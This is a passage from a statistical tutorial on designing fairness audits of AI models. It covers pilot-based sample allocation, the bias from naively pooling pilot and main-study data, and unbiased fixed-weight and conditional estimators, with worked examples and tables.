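In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, equal samples gave larger errors than proportional ones, which might seem to contradict the case for equal samples. The study simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. It grouped the answers into up to five bands by the model's reported confidence, merging any band with fewer than 25 answers. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each band got the same number of labels, 2.46 points when each band got labels in proportion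 to its size, and 2.41 points with a Neyman allocation that used the true variances.

This result does not apply to estimating a disparity. The study estimated the model's overall accuracy, so equal samples wasted labels on small groups, as in the population surveys described earlier.

The study also included a two-stage design, which labelled ten answers from each band as a pilot and then allocated the remaining labels according to each band's estimated standard deviation and number of unlabelled answers. Even perfect estimates would have helped little, because allocating by the true variances lowered the error by only 0.05 points compared with allocating by size, equivalent to saving about 4% of the labels. The pilot could use up to 50 of the 200 labels and had to divide them equally between the bands, which was the least efficient of the three allocations.

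### A rule for choosing the split

No rule is best for every audit. Yamin proves that any plan that ever changes the split in response to its pilot is less precise than an equal split for some population in which the two groups have equal standard deviations. The auditor therefore needs a reason to expect the standard deviations to differ before letting the pilot change the split, such as an earlier audit, held-out results, or knowledge that errors are very rare in one group.

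The auditor starts with a default split that needs no pilot. For accuracy or the share predicted positive, this is an equal split. For metrics that use only part of each group, each group's sample size should be proportional to 1/√P, where P is the known share of the group that the metric uses. The table then applies to any difference in standard deviations that the auditor expects beyond what P explains.

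The best measure of pilot size here is the number of times the rarer result occurs in each group. For accuracy, this is usually the number of errors. With ten errors, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16%, and using it in the plug-in allocation adds about 1% to the variance. A group needs about 50 people to produce ten errors if accuracy is 80%, and about 200 if it is 95%.

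| Expected ratio of standard deviations | Fewer than ten of the rarer result in either group | At least ten in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Default split | Default split |
| 1.5 or more | Midpoint rule with exact intervals | Midpoint rule or plug-in |

The cutoffs of 1.5 and ten are judgements, and an auditor with expensive labels might reasonably choose lower ones. Below a ratio of 1.5, even a perfect split saves less than 4% of the sample, and the résumé simulation shows that a small pilot can easily lose more than it saves. When both groups have at least ten of the rarer result, the midpoint rule and the plug-in allocation give nearly the same split.

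The midpoint rule is most useful when the pilot is small and the difference is large. Suppose the model is right for 97% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, and the pilot has 30 people from each. The best split puts 30% of the sample in group 1, and an equal split would need 16% more people. In 40% of pilots, the model would make no errors in group 1, and the plug-in allocation would leave that group out. If the model made no errors in group 1 and six in group 2, the midpoint rule would put 32% of the sample in group 1, close to the best share. If it made one error in group 1 and still six in group 2, the rule would put 36% there and need less than 2% more people than the best split.

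The midpoints are only for dividing the sample. To calculate the total sample size, the auditor should use cautious values from outside data or the upper ends of the intervals, because the midpoints are poor estimates of the standard deviations and could make the total far too small. In the ten-person example, the midpoints add up to 0.55, while the true standard deviations add up to 0.62 if the rates are 95% and 80%. The required total depends on the square of that sum, so a total calculated from the midpoints would be about 20% too small.

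## How adapting to the pilot can bias the disparity estimate

When auditors use the pilot to help decide how many people to sample in the main study, the final estimate may depend on chance variation in the pilot data. Singh and colleagues warn that adapting in this way "may bias our unfairness estimates", but their tutorial does not work out when this happens or how large the bias is.

A disparity estimate from the main study alone is unbiased however the auditor adapts the design to the pilot, as long as the main study always samples both groups. Combining the pilot data with the main study data usually causes bias. In most audits this bias is tiny if the auditor adapted the design only to the estimated variances, but it can exceed the standard error if the auditor adapted the design to the disparity in the pilot.

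### Why the main study alone is unbiased

The earlier proof for planning values from outside data also covers sample sizes chosen from the pilot. The auditor draws new people at random after choosing the sizes, and nothing that happened in the pilot changes the probability that the model is right for them. After any given pilot, therefore,

E[main-study disparity | pilot] = M₁ − M₂

The right-hand side is the same for every pilot, so averaging over all pilots leaves it unchanged. The rule may use the estimated variances, the pilot's disparity or the auditor's hunch, and the proof holds even if the auditor never writes the rule down.

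The proof requires at least one new person from each group, or one new positive from each group when estimating the true positive rate. The plug-in allocation assigns no one new to a group whose estimated variance is zero, and an auditor who then uses the pilot result for that group biases the estimate. If the model's accuracy is 95%, it is right for everyone in 60% of ten-person pilots. An auditor who reports 100% in those cases and the main-study figure in the rest will report 98% on average, three points too high.

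Very small groups need a little more care, because the people in the pilot are no longer available for the main study. For example, suppose the model is right for 160 people in a group of 200, or 80%. If it is right for 45 of the 50 people in the pilot, it is right for only 115 of the remaining 150, or 77%, so the main study will tend to underestimate the model's accuracy for the group. A pilot that comes out low has the opposite effect. These errors cancel over repeated audits, so the main study is unbiased overall, but it can be biased after a particular pilot.

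### The bias of naive pooling

Leaving out the pilot wastes labels, so auditors will be tempted to merge everything they have and take one average per group. This is naive pooling. Suppose the pilot has m people from a group and gives an average of A, and the main study has n people and gives an average of B. The merged average is

wA + (1 − w)B, where w = m/(m + n)

If the auditor fixed n in advance, the pilot's weight w is constant and the merged average is unbiased. But if n depends on the pilot's result, w does too.

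After any given pilot, B has expected value M, so the merged average has expected value M + w(A − M). Averaging over pilots gives

bias = E[w(A − M)] = E[wA] − E[w]M

Since A itself averages M, the last expression is the covariance of w and A:

bias = Cov(w, A)

The covariance is positive if the pilot tends to get a large weight when its result is too high, and negative if it tends to get one when its result is too low. *Conditional Estimation in Two-stage Adaptive Designs* (Broberg and Miller, 2017) credits the formula to *Estimation in flexible two stage designs* (Brannath, König and Bauer, 2006). For a disparity, the bias is the difference between the two groups' covariances, Cov(w₁, A₁) − Cov(w₂, A₂).

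### An exact example with two people

A pilot with two people per group is small enough that every possible outcome can be checked by hand. If the model is right for both or wrong for both, the group looks consistent and the auditor adds 2 people. If the model is right for only one, the group looks variable and the auditor adds 8. The table shows the outcomes for a group where the model's true accuracy is 0.8.

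| Pilot result | Probability | People added | Pilot's weight | Average merged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.90 |
| One right | 0.32 | 8 | 1/5 | 0.74 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.40 |

The first row's average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.90, and the other two follow in the same way. Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives

0.64 × 0.90 + 0.32 × 0.74 + 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.8288

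In a second group with a true accuracy of 0.5, "both right" and "both wrong" are equally likely and their errors cancel, so the merged accuracy averages exactly 0.5. The true disparity is 0.30, but naive pooling gives 0.3288 on average, which overstates it by 2.9 percentage points. The main study alone would average 0.30.

Suppose we run the audit of the first group 100 times, with each pilot result turning up as often as its probability implies. The 68 small audits include 272 people and the 32 large ones include 320. Across all 592 people, the model is right for 473.6, which is exactly 80%, so the pooled data are not biased. The bias appears when we average the audits' separate percentages, because a four-person audit that began with two lucky results counts as much as a ten-person audit.

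Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove a formula that captures this. (A multi-armed bandit is a procedure that decides after each observation which of several sources to sample next.) If N is the total number of people sampled from a group, then

bias = −Cov(merged average, N) / E[N]

The merged average is biased upward when smaller audits have higher results. In the example, E[N] is 5.92 and the covariance is −0.1705, which again gives a bias of 0.0288.

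For a general accuracy M, the bias in this design is 0.3M(1 − M)(2M − 1). It is zero at accuracies of 0, 0.5 and 1, and close to its largest at 0.8. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1984), in *Results on Double Sample Estimation for the Binomial Distribution*, showed that the merged proportion cannot be unbiased at every accuracy when the size of the second sample depends on the first. A different rule for choosing the second sample could therefore remove the bias only at particular accuracies, as this one does at 0.5.

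### Which way the bias goes

For a yes/no outcome, a group's estimated variance is A(1 − A), where A is the group's rate in the pilot. If A is near 0 or 1, the estimated variance is small, so the auditor samples few new people from the group and the pilot keeps a large weight in the final estimate. If A is near one half, the estimated variance is large, so the auditor samples many new people and the pilot has little weight.

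Suppose the model is right for 90% of a group. If the pilot happens to show 96%, the estimated variance is too low, so the main study is small and does little to correct the pilot's error. If the pilot shows 84%, the estimated variance is too high, so the main study is larger and corrects more of the error. Naively pooling the two studies therefore overestimates the group's accuracy on average. More generally, it biases rates away from one half, so it underestimates accuracies below 50% and small false positive rates.

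This bias does not arise when outcomes are normally distributed and the auditor estimates the variance within each group. In a normal sample, the average and the sample variance are independent, so a weight that depends only on the estimated variance is independent of A, and Cov(w, A) is zero. An audit that compares average scores, such as the match scores of a face-recognition system, may come close to this case. In an audit that counts right and wrong answers, the estimated variance depends on the estimated rate, because the same count determines both.

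Even with normal data, the bias returns if the auditor calculates one variance from everyone in the pilot without separating the groups. Clinical trials often do this so that nobody learns which treatment is ahead, and an auditor might likewise want to avoid seeing the disparity early. But the variance of the mixed sample increases with the gap between the groups, so a pilot that overstates the gap leads to a larger main study and gets less weight in the merged estimate. Posch, Klinglmueller and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment*, prove that if a larger estimated variance always leads to a larger main study, the merged estimate is biased toward zero whenever a true difference exists. If there is no true difference, the estimate is unbiased.

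In the simulations, the bias could be substantial when the first wave had only 8 people per group, but it was small for larger first waves. The effect should be slight for most audits. For example, with group accuracies of 90% and 80%, the gap between them contributes 0.0025 to a total variance of 0.1275, or about 2%.

### How large the bias usually is

The two-person pilot exaggerates the problem. For a realistic pilot, the delta method gives the size of the bias. Let the auditor make n proportional to the estimated standard deviation √(A(1 − A)). Near the true rate M, a small increase in A changes n by

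n(1 − 2M) / (2M(1 − M))

per unit of A. An increase of one person in n changes the weight m/(m + n) by −m/(m + n)². Multiplying these two slopes gives the slope of w with respect to A. Multiplying that by the variance of A, which is M(1 − M)/m, gives the covariance:

bias ≈ (2M − 1)n / (2(m + n)²)

With an accuracy of 0.9, a pilot of 50 and a main sample of 450, the bias is 0.8 × 450 / (2 × 500²) = 0.00072, or 0.07 percentage points. The standard error of the merged accuracy is √(0.09/500) = 0.0134, or 1.3 percentage points, so the bias is about a twentieth of the standard error.

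A pilot of m people has only m + 1 possible results, so adding up w(A − M) over all of them is an easy way to check the approximation. The table gives the results for an accuracy of 0.9. In each row, the main sample would bring the group's total to 500 if the pilot estimated the standard deviation correctly. The third column uses pseudo-counts to estimate the standard deviation, and the last uses the raw pilot rate. All figures are in percentage points.

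| Pilot size | Formula | Exact, with pseudo-counts | Exact, with the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The formula works well when the auditor uses pseudo-counts, but it fails badly for small pilots with the raw rate, because some of them contain no errors. A ten-person pilot has no errors 35% of the time. When that happens, the raw rule adds nobody, so the "merged" accuracy is the pilot's own 100%. This is another reason never to accept an estimated variance of zero. With that safeguard, even a pilot of ten causes almost no bias, because a pilot that small has almost no weight.

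The effect on the disparity is often smaller still, because the groups' biases partly cancel. Suppose a second group has an accuracy of 0.8 and the same rule gives it a main sample of 600. Its bias is about 0.04 points in the same direction, so naive pooling overstates the 10-point disparity by about 0.03 points, compared with a standard error of 2.1 points. When the model is right more than half the time in both groups and this rule makes each main sample larger than the pilot, the group with the higher accuracy has the larger upward bias, so naive pooling slightly overstates the disparity.

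The formula assumes that each group's main sample depends only on that group's own standard deviation. If the auditor fixes the total and uses the pilot only to split it, a high estimate for one group raises that group's sample less than proportionally. This multiplies the bias in each group by the other group's share of the sample, usually about half. If the pilot also sets the total through the sample-size formula, the multiplier is one plus the group's own share, or about 1.5.

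For the true positive rate, m and n stand for the numbers of positives. In the diagnostic audit, the pilot of 60 people per group has an expected 30 positives from group A and 12 from group B, and the main study has about 278 and 202 positives. If the pilot sets both the total sample size and the split between groups, naive pooling overstates each group's true positive rate by 0.1 to 0.2 points. These biases mostly cancel in the disparity, whose standard error is about 4 points.

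Lin and colleagues note that data scientists often stay with equal sampling partly because they worry that a naive analysis of adaptively collected data would be biased. That worry is a weak reason to avoid adaptive sampling when the adaptation uses only variances and the pilot has a reasonable number of errors. The risk of a badly chosen split, described in the previous section, matters much more.

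The same calculation covers outcomes that are not yes/no. The average and variance of a sample are correlated when the distribution is skewed, and the bias is approximately

−n × (third central moment) / (2σ²(m + n)²)

where the third central moment is the average cubed distance from the mean. It is positive for outcomes with a long upper tail, such as waiting times, so naive pooling understates their averages. For an accuracy above 50%, the rare errors form a lower tail, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

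### Adapting to the disparity itself

The bias can be much larger if the auditor decides whether to stop, continue or enlarge the study based on the gap in the pilot. The weight then depends directly on the quantity the auditor wants to estimate, rather than on a variance that is only loosely related to it.

Broberg and Miller analyse a two-stage design of this kind for clinical trials. After the first 50 of a planned 100 observations, the researcher stops if the observed effect is low, raises the total to 150 if the effect is promising, and keeps the total at 100 if the effect is already large. Each observation is a single normally distributed value, but the mathematics also applies to an audit with equal groups if each observation represents one person from each group. The table applies their formulas to a model that is right for 90% of one group and 80% of the other. The auditor uses cutoffs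 of 5 and 15 points and reports the merged estimate.

| Disparity in the pilot | Final size of each group | How often | Average reported disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points or less | 50 (stop) | 24% | 0.8 points |
| 5 to 15 points | 150 (enlarge) | 52% | 10.0 points |
| More than 15 points | 100 (as planned) | 24% | 14.6 points |

The true disparity is 10 points and the estimates average 8.9 overall, so the audit understates the disparity by 1.1 points on average. An audit of about the same size that adapted only to the estimated variances would be off by less than 0.1 points.

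The direction of the bias depends on which cutoff is closer to the true disparity. Near the lower cutoff, a larger pilot gap leads to more data collection, which dilutes overestimates but not underestimates, so the bias is negative. Near the upper cutoff, a larger gap leads to less data collection, so the bias is positive. If the true disparity were 20 points and the variances stayed the same, this design would overstate it by about 0.2 points.

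The errors in the separate rows of the table are larger than the overall figure. In *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022) distinguish the unconditional bias, averaged over every path a trial could take, from the conditional bias among trials that took a particular path. In their example, a trial may stop halfway if the treatment looks very effective. The unconditional bias is small, but the trials that stop early can greatly exaggerate the benefit, especially if they are small. The two views can lead to different choices of estimator, and Robertson and colleagues report no consensus on which matters more, though they slightly prefer the conditional view. That view seems right for a reader of a single audit, who knows whether it stopped early. In the table, a reader of an audit that stopped after the pilot would see almost no disparity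 on average, even though the model makes mistakes twice as often in one group as in the other.

An auditor who wants to expose an unfair model may follow a simpler rule and publish as soon as the evidence looks bad enough. Suppose the auditor stops after 50 people per group if the pilot disparity is above 10 points and otherwise adds 450 per group. Half the audits stop early, with an average estimate of 15.6 points, and the rest average 9.4 points. The overall average is 12.5 points, which overstates the disparity by 2.5 points, more than the 2.2-point standard error of a full study of 500 per group. Adapting to the variances gave a bias of 0.03 points with almost the same numbers of people.

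Stopping at the first sign of trouble is worse. Shin and colleagues calculate what happens when a researcher samples until the first success and then reports the success rate. An auditor who labels cases until the model makes its first mistake, and then reports the error rate, is doing the same thing. If the true error rate is 5%, the reported rate will average nearly 16%. (Labelling until the sample contains a set number of positives is still safe, because that decision to stop ignores the model's mistakes.)

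A larger audit can reduce this bias without making it smaller relative to the sampling error. Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2017), in *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial*, study trials with normal outcomes that may stop at several planned points, depending on the results so far. They prove that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of observations at the first of these points, and that no faster rate holds in general. The standard error shrinks at the same rate.

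When the design responds only to variances, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m if the pilot and the main study grow together. Making both waves ten times larger would cut the variance-based bias in the group with 90% accuracy from 0.07 points to 0.007. The same change would cut the bias from early stopping only from 2.5 points to 0.8, and the standard error of the full study would be 0.7. The cause is the cutoff. However large the pilot, a result slightly above the cutoff leads to a very different weight from a result slightly below it, whereas a more precise variance estimate makes the weight vary less and less. (If the true disparity is far from any cutoff, a large pilot will almost always lead to the same decision, and the bias disappears.)

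The MUSEC trial, described by Robertson and colleagues, illustrates the mechanism. It tested a cannabis extract against muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. At the interim analysis, 27 of 101 patients on the extract and 12 of 97 on placebo had relief, a difference of 14.4 percentage points. The researchers used these results to cut the planned total from 400 patients to 300. The difference was 11.4 points among patients who joined later and 13.7 points in the combined data. The first wave, analyzed at the interim, made up about 71% of the final data, compared with half under the original plan. One trial cannot prove bias, since the second wave could just as easily have shown a larger difference. But a rule that cuts the sample after a good result always gives good first waves extra weight.

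Researchers rarely correct for this bias, even in medicine, where statisticians have known about it for decades. Robertson and colleagues cite a review of 68 trials, published in leading journals, that planned early looks at their data. Of the 46 that stopped early, only 3 reported using any bias correction.

### The worst that any rule can do

Auditors often don't write down how the pilot will affect the main study, and then they can't calculate the covariance. For such cases, *Precision of maximum likelihood estimation in adaptive designs* (Graf, Gutjahr and Brannath, 2015) finds the adaptation rule that makes the bias as large as possible. It assumes normal data with the same known variance in both groups and a first wave split equally between them.

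If the second wave can be any size in either group, including zero, the bias can be at most 0.56 times the standard error of the first-wave difference, whatever the true means are. For a pilot of 50 per group with accuracies of 90% and 80%, that standard error is 7.1 points, so the limit is about 4 points. To reach the limit, an auditor would have to stop sampling a group whenever its pilot error exaggerates the disparity and otherwise keep sampling it indefinitely. No auditor could do this without knowing the true accuracies, so the actual bias should be smaller.

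If the auditor commits to making each group's main sample at least r times its pilot sample, the limit is divided by 1 + r, because the pilot's weight can never exceed 1/(1 + r). This holds whatever else the auditor does after seeing the pilot. Setting r = 1 halves the limit to 2 points, and r = 9 cuts it to 0.4 points.

Limiting the maximum size of the second wave helps too. Graf and colleagues consider a first wave half as large as a trial would need for 90% power. The bias is at most 3% of the effect the trial was designed to detect if the second wave must be between one and two times the size of the first, and at most 12% if it can be anywhere from zero to twice the size. They also show that fixing the final size of one group and adapting only the other halves the maximum bias when there is no upper cap, since the fixed group's average is then unbiased. An auditor who adapts to the pilot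 can therefore keep the bias small by committing to a large main study, but the pilot then makes up so little of the data that including it hardly improves the precision.

### Choosing which audits to report

An auditor can also introduce bias by using the pilots to choose what to study. Shin and colleagues prove that choosing the source with the highest observed average overstates that average, just as stopping on a high result does. By contrast, sampling more from a source because its results are high understates its average. An audit that does all of these can be biased in either direction.

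Suppose an auditor pilots five hiring models and continues with the one that has the largest estimated disparity. All five have a true disparity of 5 points, and each pilot estimate has a standard error of 7 points. The largest of five independent normal errors is on average 1.16 standard errors above zero, so the chosen model's pilot estimate will average about 13 points. If the main study is as large as the pilot, pooling the two samples gives an average estimate of about 9 points. If it is nine times as large, pooling gives about 5.8 points. The main study alone gives 5 points on average, because the auditor chose the model before sampling the new people.

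When an auditor drops audits whose pilots suggest little disparity, each published main study is also still unbiased for the model it examined. (The section on pilots gives other reasons to avoid this practice.) But averaging the published disparities overestimates how unfair models are in general, because models with worrying pilots tend to have larger disparities and results for the others are never published.

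Leaving out the pilot does not prevent bias if publication depends on the main study's result. In the worked example from the first section, with 100 people per group, the true disparity is 10 points and the test detects it 52% of the time. If auditors publish only significant results showing that disparity, the published estimates will average 13.9 points. The proof that the main study is unbiased averages over every sample the auditor might have drawn, including those whose results would not be published. An auditor can protect against this bias by announcing the main study before it begins and publishing the result whatever it is.

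## Pooling pilot and main data without bias

An auditor who reports only the main study avoids the bias that adaptation can cause, but leaves the pilot's labels out of the final estimate. Singh and colleagues instead recommend "pooling estimates from pilot and main studies". They give no formula and refer readers to Singh and Chunara's *Measures of Disparity and their Efficient Estimation*.

The naive pooling of the previous section merges the data from everyone sampled from a group and takes one average. Fixed-weight pooling combines estimates instead. The auditor calculates one disparity from the pilot and another from the main study, then averages the two using weights chosen before seeing the pilot. The result is unbiased.

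### Why fixed weights remove the bias

Write Û_P for the disparity estimated from the pilot, Û_M for the one from the main study, and w for the pilot's weight. The pooled estimate is

wÛ_P + (1 − w)Û_M

The auditor chose the pilot's sample sizes before collecting any data, so Û_P averages the true disparity U over repeated studies. Û_M averages U after any given pilot, so it also averages U over all pilots. Since w is a constant,

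E[wÛ_P + (1 − w)Û_M] = wU + (1 − w)U = U

Under naive pooling, the weight w depends on the pilot, and the bias is the covariance between w and the pilot's result. Fixing w in advance makes this covariance zero, which removes the bias. Broberg and Miller likewise show that any predetermined weights produce an unbiased estimate in a clinical trial, provided the trial cannot stop after the first wave.

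That condition matters because an audit that stops after the pilot has no Û_M to average. The earlier auditor stops if a pilot of 50 per group shows a disparity above 10 points, and otherwise adds 450 per group. Giving the pilot a fixed weight of 0.1 in the audits that continue changes nothing, since 50/500 is already 0.1, and the estimates still overstate the disparity by 2.5 points on average. Fixed weights prevent this bias only if the auditor commits to a main study in both groups.

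The two-person pilot from the previous section shows the bias disappearing. The model's true accuracy in the first group is 0.8, and the auditor adds 2 people if the pilot results agree and 8 if they differ. The last two columns give the average estimate after each pilot result.

| Pilot result | Probability | Merged data | Fixed pilot weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
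| One right | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Average over all pilots | | 0.8288 | 0.8000 |

With fixed weights, the estimate in each row is still off by 0.4 times the pilot's error, but the errors now average to zero: 0.64 × 0.08 − 0.32 × 0.12 − 0.04 × 0.32 = 0. The second group's estimate averages its true accuracy of 0.5 under both methods. The estimated disparity therefore averages the correct 0.30 rather than 0.3288.

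Removing the bias can lower or raise the typical error in the estimated disparity (the square root of the average squared error). Merging the data gives a typical error of 29.8 percentage points. A pilot weight of 0.4 lowers it to 28.8, and a weight of 0.25 raises it to 30.2.

The variance of the pooled estimate is also simple. After any pilot, the main study's error averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with the pilot's error, even though the pilot influenced the main study's design. If V_P and V_M are the variances of the two estimates,

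variance of the pooled estimate = w²V_P + (1 − w)²V_M

where V_M is averaged over the main studies that different pilots would have led to.

### Pooling the diagnostic audit

Suppose the auditor of the diagnostic model plans a pilot of 200 people, 100 from each group, and a main study of 1,400. In the protocol, the auditor fixes both totals and sets the pilot's weight at 200/1,600 = 0.125. Only how the main study is split between the groups depends on the pilot, and the auditor samples 500 people from group A and 900 from group B.

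| | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Positives the model found in A | 42 of 50 (84%) | 199 of 252 (79%) |
| Positives the model found in B | 14 of 20 (70%) | 126 of 180 (70%) |
| Disparity in the true positive rate | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The pooled estimate is

0.125 × 0.14 + 0.875 × 0.09 = 0.096

With the true group variances of 0.32 and 1.05, the pilot's standard error is √(0.32/100 + 1.05/100) = 0.117 and the main study's is √(0.32/500 + 1.05/900) = 0.0425. The pooled standard error is

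√(0.125² × 0.117² + 0.875² × 0.0425²) = 0.040

Without the pilot data, the auditor would have to sample about 183 more people in the main study to get the improvement from 0.0425 to 0.040. The pilot's 200 people are therefore nearly as useful as 200 extra people in the main study.

Yamin notes that including the pilot in the final estimate eases the trade-off between pilot size and main study size. Here, using a pilot to choose the split reduces the standard error only if the pilot data are pooled. An auditor who skipped the pilot and split all 1,600 people equally would get a standard error of 0.0414, compared with 0.0425 from running the pilot and discarding its data, and 0.040 from running it and pooling.

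*Batch Adaptive Designs to Improve Efficiency in Social Science Experiments* (Blackwell, Pashley and Valentino, 2023) estimates that the same kind of design, in which a pilot guides an approximate Neyman allocation for a larger second batch, could cut sample sizes by more, 15% to 30%. The estimate is based on a review of how much variances differed between treatments in recent political science experiments. The paper also extends the design to experiments with several treatments and derives an unbiased estimator for it.

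With only two groups, a perfect split saves 15% when one standard deviation is about 2.4 times the other, and 30% when it is about 4.8 times. The ratio in the diagnostic audit is 1.8, and ratios for accuracy are usually smaller, so few audits are likely to save as much as Blackwell and colleagues report.

Fixed-weight pooling needs a usable estimate from each wave. Simulations of batched experiments by Kemper and Rostam-Afschar suggest that inference needs about 20 observations per batch when there are two arms. For the true positive rate, the auditor should count positives instead of people, and can set a minimum number of positives for each group in the pilot, as described earlier.

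### Weights that only look fixed

The weight of 0.125 is the pilot's share of all the people sampled, and it was fixed only because the auditor had set the main study's total in advance. If the pilot also determines that total, n, then its share, 200/(200 + n), depends on its results. The pilot would have a weight of 0.167 with a main study of 1,000 people and 0.091 with one of 2,000. Even if the auditor averaged two separate estimates, as recommended, the weight would again covary with the pilot's results, and the combined estimate could be biased.

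Weighting each wave by the inverse of its estimated variance, as meta-analyses often do, has a similar problem. A pilot that happens to contain few errors has a small estimated variance, so it looks precise and gets too much weight.

When the pilot sets the total, the auditor should write a number into the protocol. The best number is

w* = V_M/(V_P + V_M)

and using w instead raises the variance above its minimum by a fraction

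(w − w*)² / [w*(1 − w*)]

Ignoring the pilot means setting w to zero, so pooling is more precise than the main study alone whenever w is positive and less than 2w*. The table shows what happens in the diagnostic audit if the protocol fixes the weight at 0.125 but the main study is half or twice the expected size.

| Size of the main study | Best pilot weight | Standard error, main study alone | Standard error, weight of 0.125 | Standard error, best weight |
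|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.209 | 0.0601 | 0.0546 | 0.0535 |
| 1,400 | 0.117 | 0.0425 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 2,800 | 0.062 | 0.0301 | 0.0301 | 0.0291 |

At 2,800 people, the weight is just over twice the best value, and the pilot no longer helps. A weight that is slightly too low is therefore safer. Broberg and Miller report Chang's suggestion for achieving this, which is to divide the size of the first wave by the average of the planned total and the largest total allowed. With a pilot of 200, a planned total of 1,600 and a limit of 3,000, the weight is 200/2,300 = 0.087. If the main study has the expected 1,400 people, the variance with this weight is less than 1% above the minimum.

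Lawrence and Hung proposed a compromise that weights the pilot as if the main study's size were the geometric mean of its planned and actual sizes. If the auditor planned 1,400 people and sampled 2,800, that size is √(1,400 × 2,800) = 1,980, so the pilot's weight is 200/2,180 = 0.092, between the fixed weight of 0.125 and the 0.067 that merging would give. For normal data with a known variance, and a main study that always takes place, the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, although its average can still differ from the true value.

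The auditor also has to decide in advance whether to include the pilot. In the diagnostic audit, an auditor who included the pilot only when it increased the estimated disparity would overstate the disparity by 0.6 points on average, even though the pilot's weight would always be either 0 or 0.125.

### How much naive pooling would have mattered

If the auditor of the diagnostic model had merged the raw data instead, the true positive rates would have been 241/302 = 79.8% in group A and 140/200 = 70.0% in group B, a disparity of 0.098. Merging gives the pilot a weight of 17% in group A, where it supplied 50 of the 302 positives, and 10% in group B.

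The choice between merging and fixed weights hardly matters here. By the formula in the previous section, merging biases the disparity estimate by less than 0.05 percentage points, because the auditor used only the estimated variances. Merging gives a standard error of 0.0398, slightly lower than the 0.0400 from fixed weights.

Fixed weights are more valuable when the auditor may have chosen the main sample size in response to the pilot disparity. Suppose the true accuracies are 90% and 80%, and the auditor pilots 50 people per group. If the pilot disparity is above 10 points, the auditor adds 50 people per group. Otherwise, the auditor adds 450. Merging the data overstates the disparity by 1.1 points on average, while pooling with fixed weights has no bias.

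Merging still has the smaller typical error, 3.9 points compared with 4.2 for the best fixed weight. Merging gives a large main study more weight, whereas a fixed weight treats a main study of 50 per group the same as one of 450. An auditor who only wanted to get as close to the truth as possible might reasonably accept the bias. But companies often dispute audit results, and a method that tends to exaggerate the disparity is hard to defend. The auditor can also avoid most of the trade-off by setting the total in advance.

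### Weighting by sampling probability

Fixed-weight pooling assumes that the auditor collects the main study as one batch, with a set number of people from each group. An auditor may instead choose each new case's group at random and adjust the probabilities as labels come in. Lin and colleagues analyse estimators for this kind of sampling, starting with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by the probability of sampling its group at that step.

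Suppose the next case comes from group g with probability p, and the model's accuracy in that group is M. If the case comes from g, it contributes X/p to the group's estimate, where X is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Otherwise, it contributes 0. The average contribution is p × M/p = M for any positive p, however the auditor used earlier results to choose it.

With an equally split pilot, the estimator weights the pilot average by the pilot's share of the total sample size and gives the remaining weight to the later contributions. This is a form of fixed-weight pooling, so the total must again be fixed in advance. Every group must also have a positive probability of being sampled at every step, which rules out a plug-in allocation that gives a group no further sample.

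The weakness of this estimator is its variance. Each contribution after the pilot has variance

σ²/p + M²(1/p − 1)

The second term comes from not knowing which group the next case will be from. With an accuracy of 90% and p = 0.5, the first term is 0.18 and the second is 0.81, for a total of 0.99. If the auditor estimated the error rate of 10% instead, the second term would be 0.01 and the total 0.19. The auditor would be using the same data to answer the same question, but the variance is about five times as large when estimating accuracy.

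Lin and colleagues avoid this by measuring each result from the group's pilot average. A case then contributes the pilot average plus, if it comes from group g, (X − pilot average)/p. This still averages M, because the pilot average that the formula adds cancels the one it subtracts. The variance becomes

σ²/p + (M − pilot average)²(1/p − 1)

If the pilot accuracy is 86% and the true accuracy is 90%, the second term is 0.0016, so it adds less than 1% to the variance.

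An auditor who samples an exact number from each group needs neither formula. In that case p is the group's share of the main sample, and dividing by p makes the main-study contributions in both formulas add up to the group's ordinary average. Probability weighting is therefore useful mainly when the number sampled from each group is random or when the auditor changes the probabilities during the main study.

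### Estimates that stay unbiased after a particular pilot

Fixed-weight pooling is unbiased on average over all the pilots an auditor might have run, but biased given the result of a particular pilot. If the true disparity in the diagnostic audit is 0.10 and the pilot shows 0.14, the pooled estimate will average 0.105 over repeated main studies, while the estimate from the main study alone will average 0.10.

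Broberg and Miller describe an estimator between these two. It applies when the pilot disparity falls into one of a few preset ranges, each with its own sample size for the main study. Among all estimators that are unbiased within each range, it has the smallest variance. The main-study estimate is also unbiased within each range, and Broberg and Miller's estimator is the expected value of that estimate given the merged estimate and the range that the pilot disparity fell into.

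For the top range, where the pilot disparity was above a cutoff c, the formula is

estimate = merged estimate − b × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (merged estimate − c)/a

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function, and s_P and s_M are the standard errors of the pilot and main waves. The other two terms are a = s_P²/√(s_P² + s_M²) and b = s_M²/√(s_P² + s_M²).

The three-range design from the previous section, with accuracies of 90% and 80%, adds 50 people per group when the pilot disparity is above 15 points. Both waves then have a standard error of 7.1 points, so a and b are both 5 points. If the pilot shows a disparity of 20 points and the main study shows 8, the merged estimate is 14 and z is −0.2. The correction is 4.6 points, so the corrected estimate is 9.4. The merged estimate is below the cutoff that the pilot exceeded, which suggests that the pilot estimate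 was too high, so the correction moves the merged estimate most of the way towards the main study's.

The results can also look strange. If the pilot shows 20 points and the main study 18, the estimate is 17.2, lower than either wave. An auditor could justify this figure mathematically but might struggle to explain it to a court.

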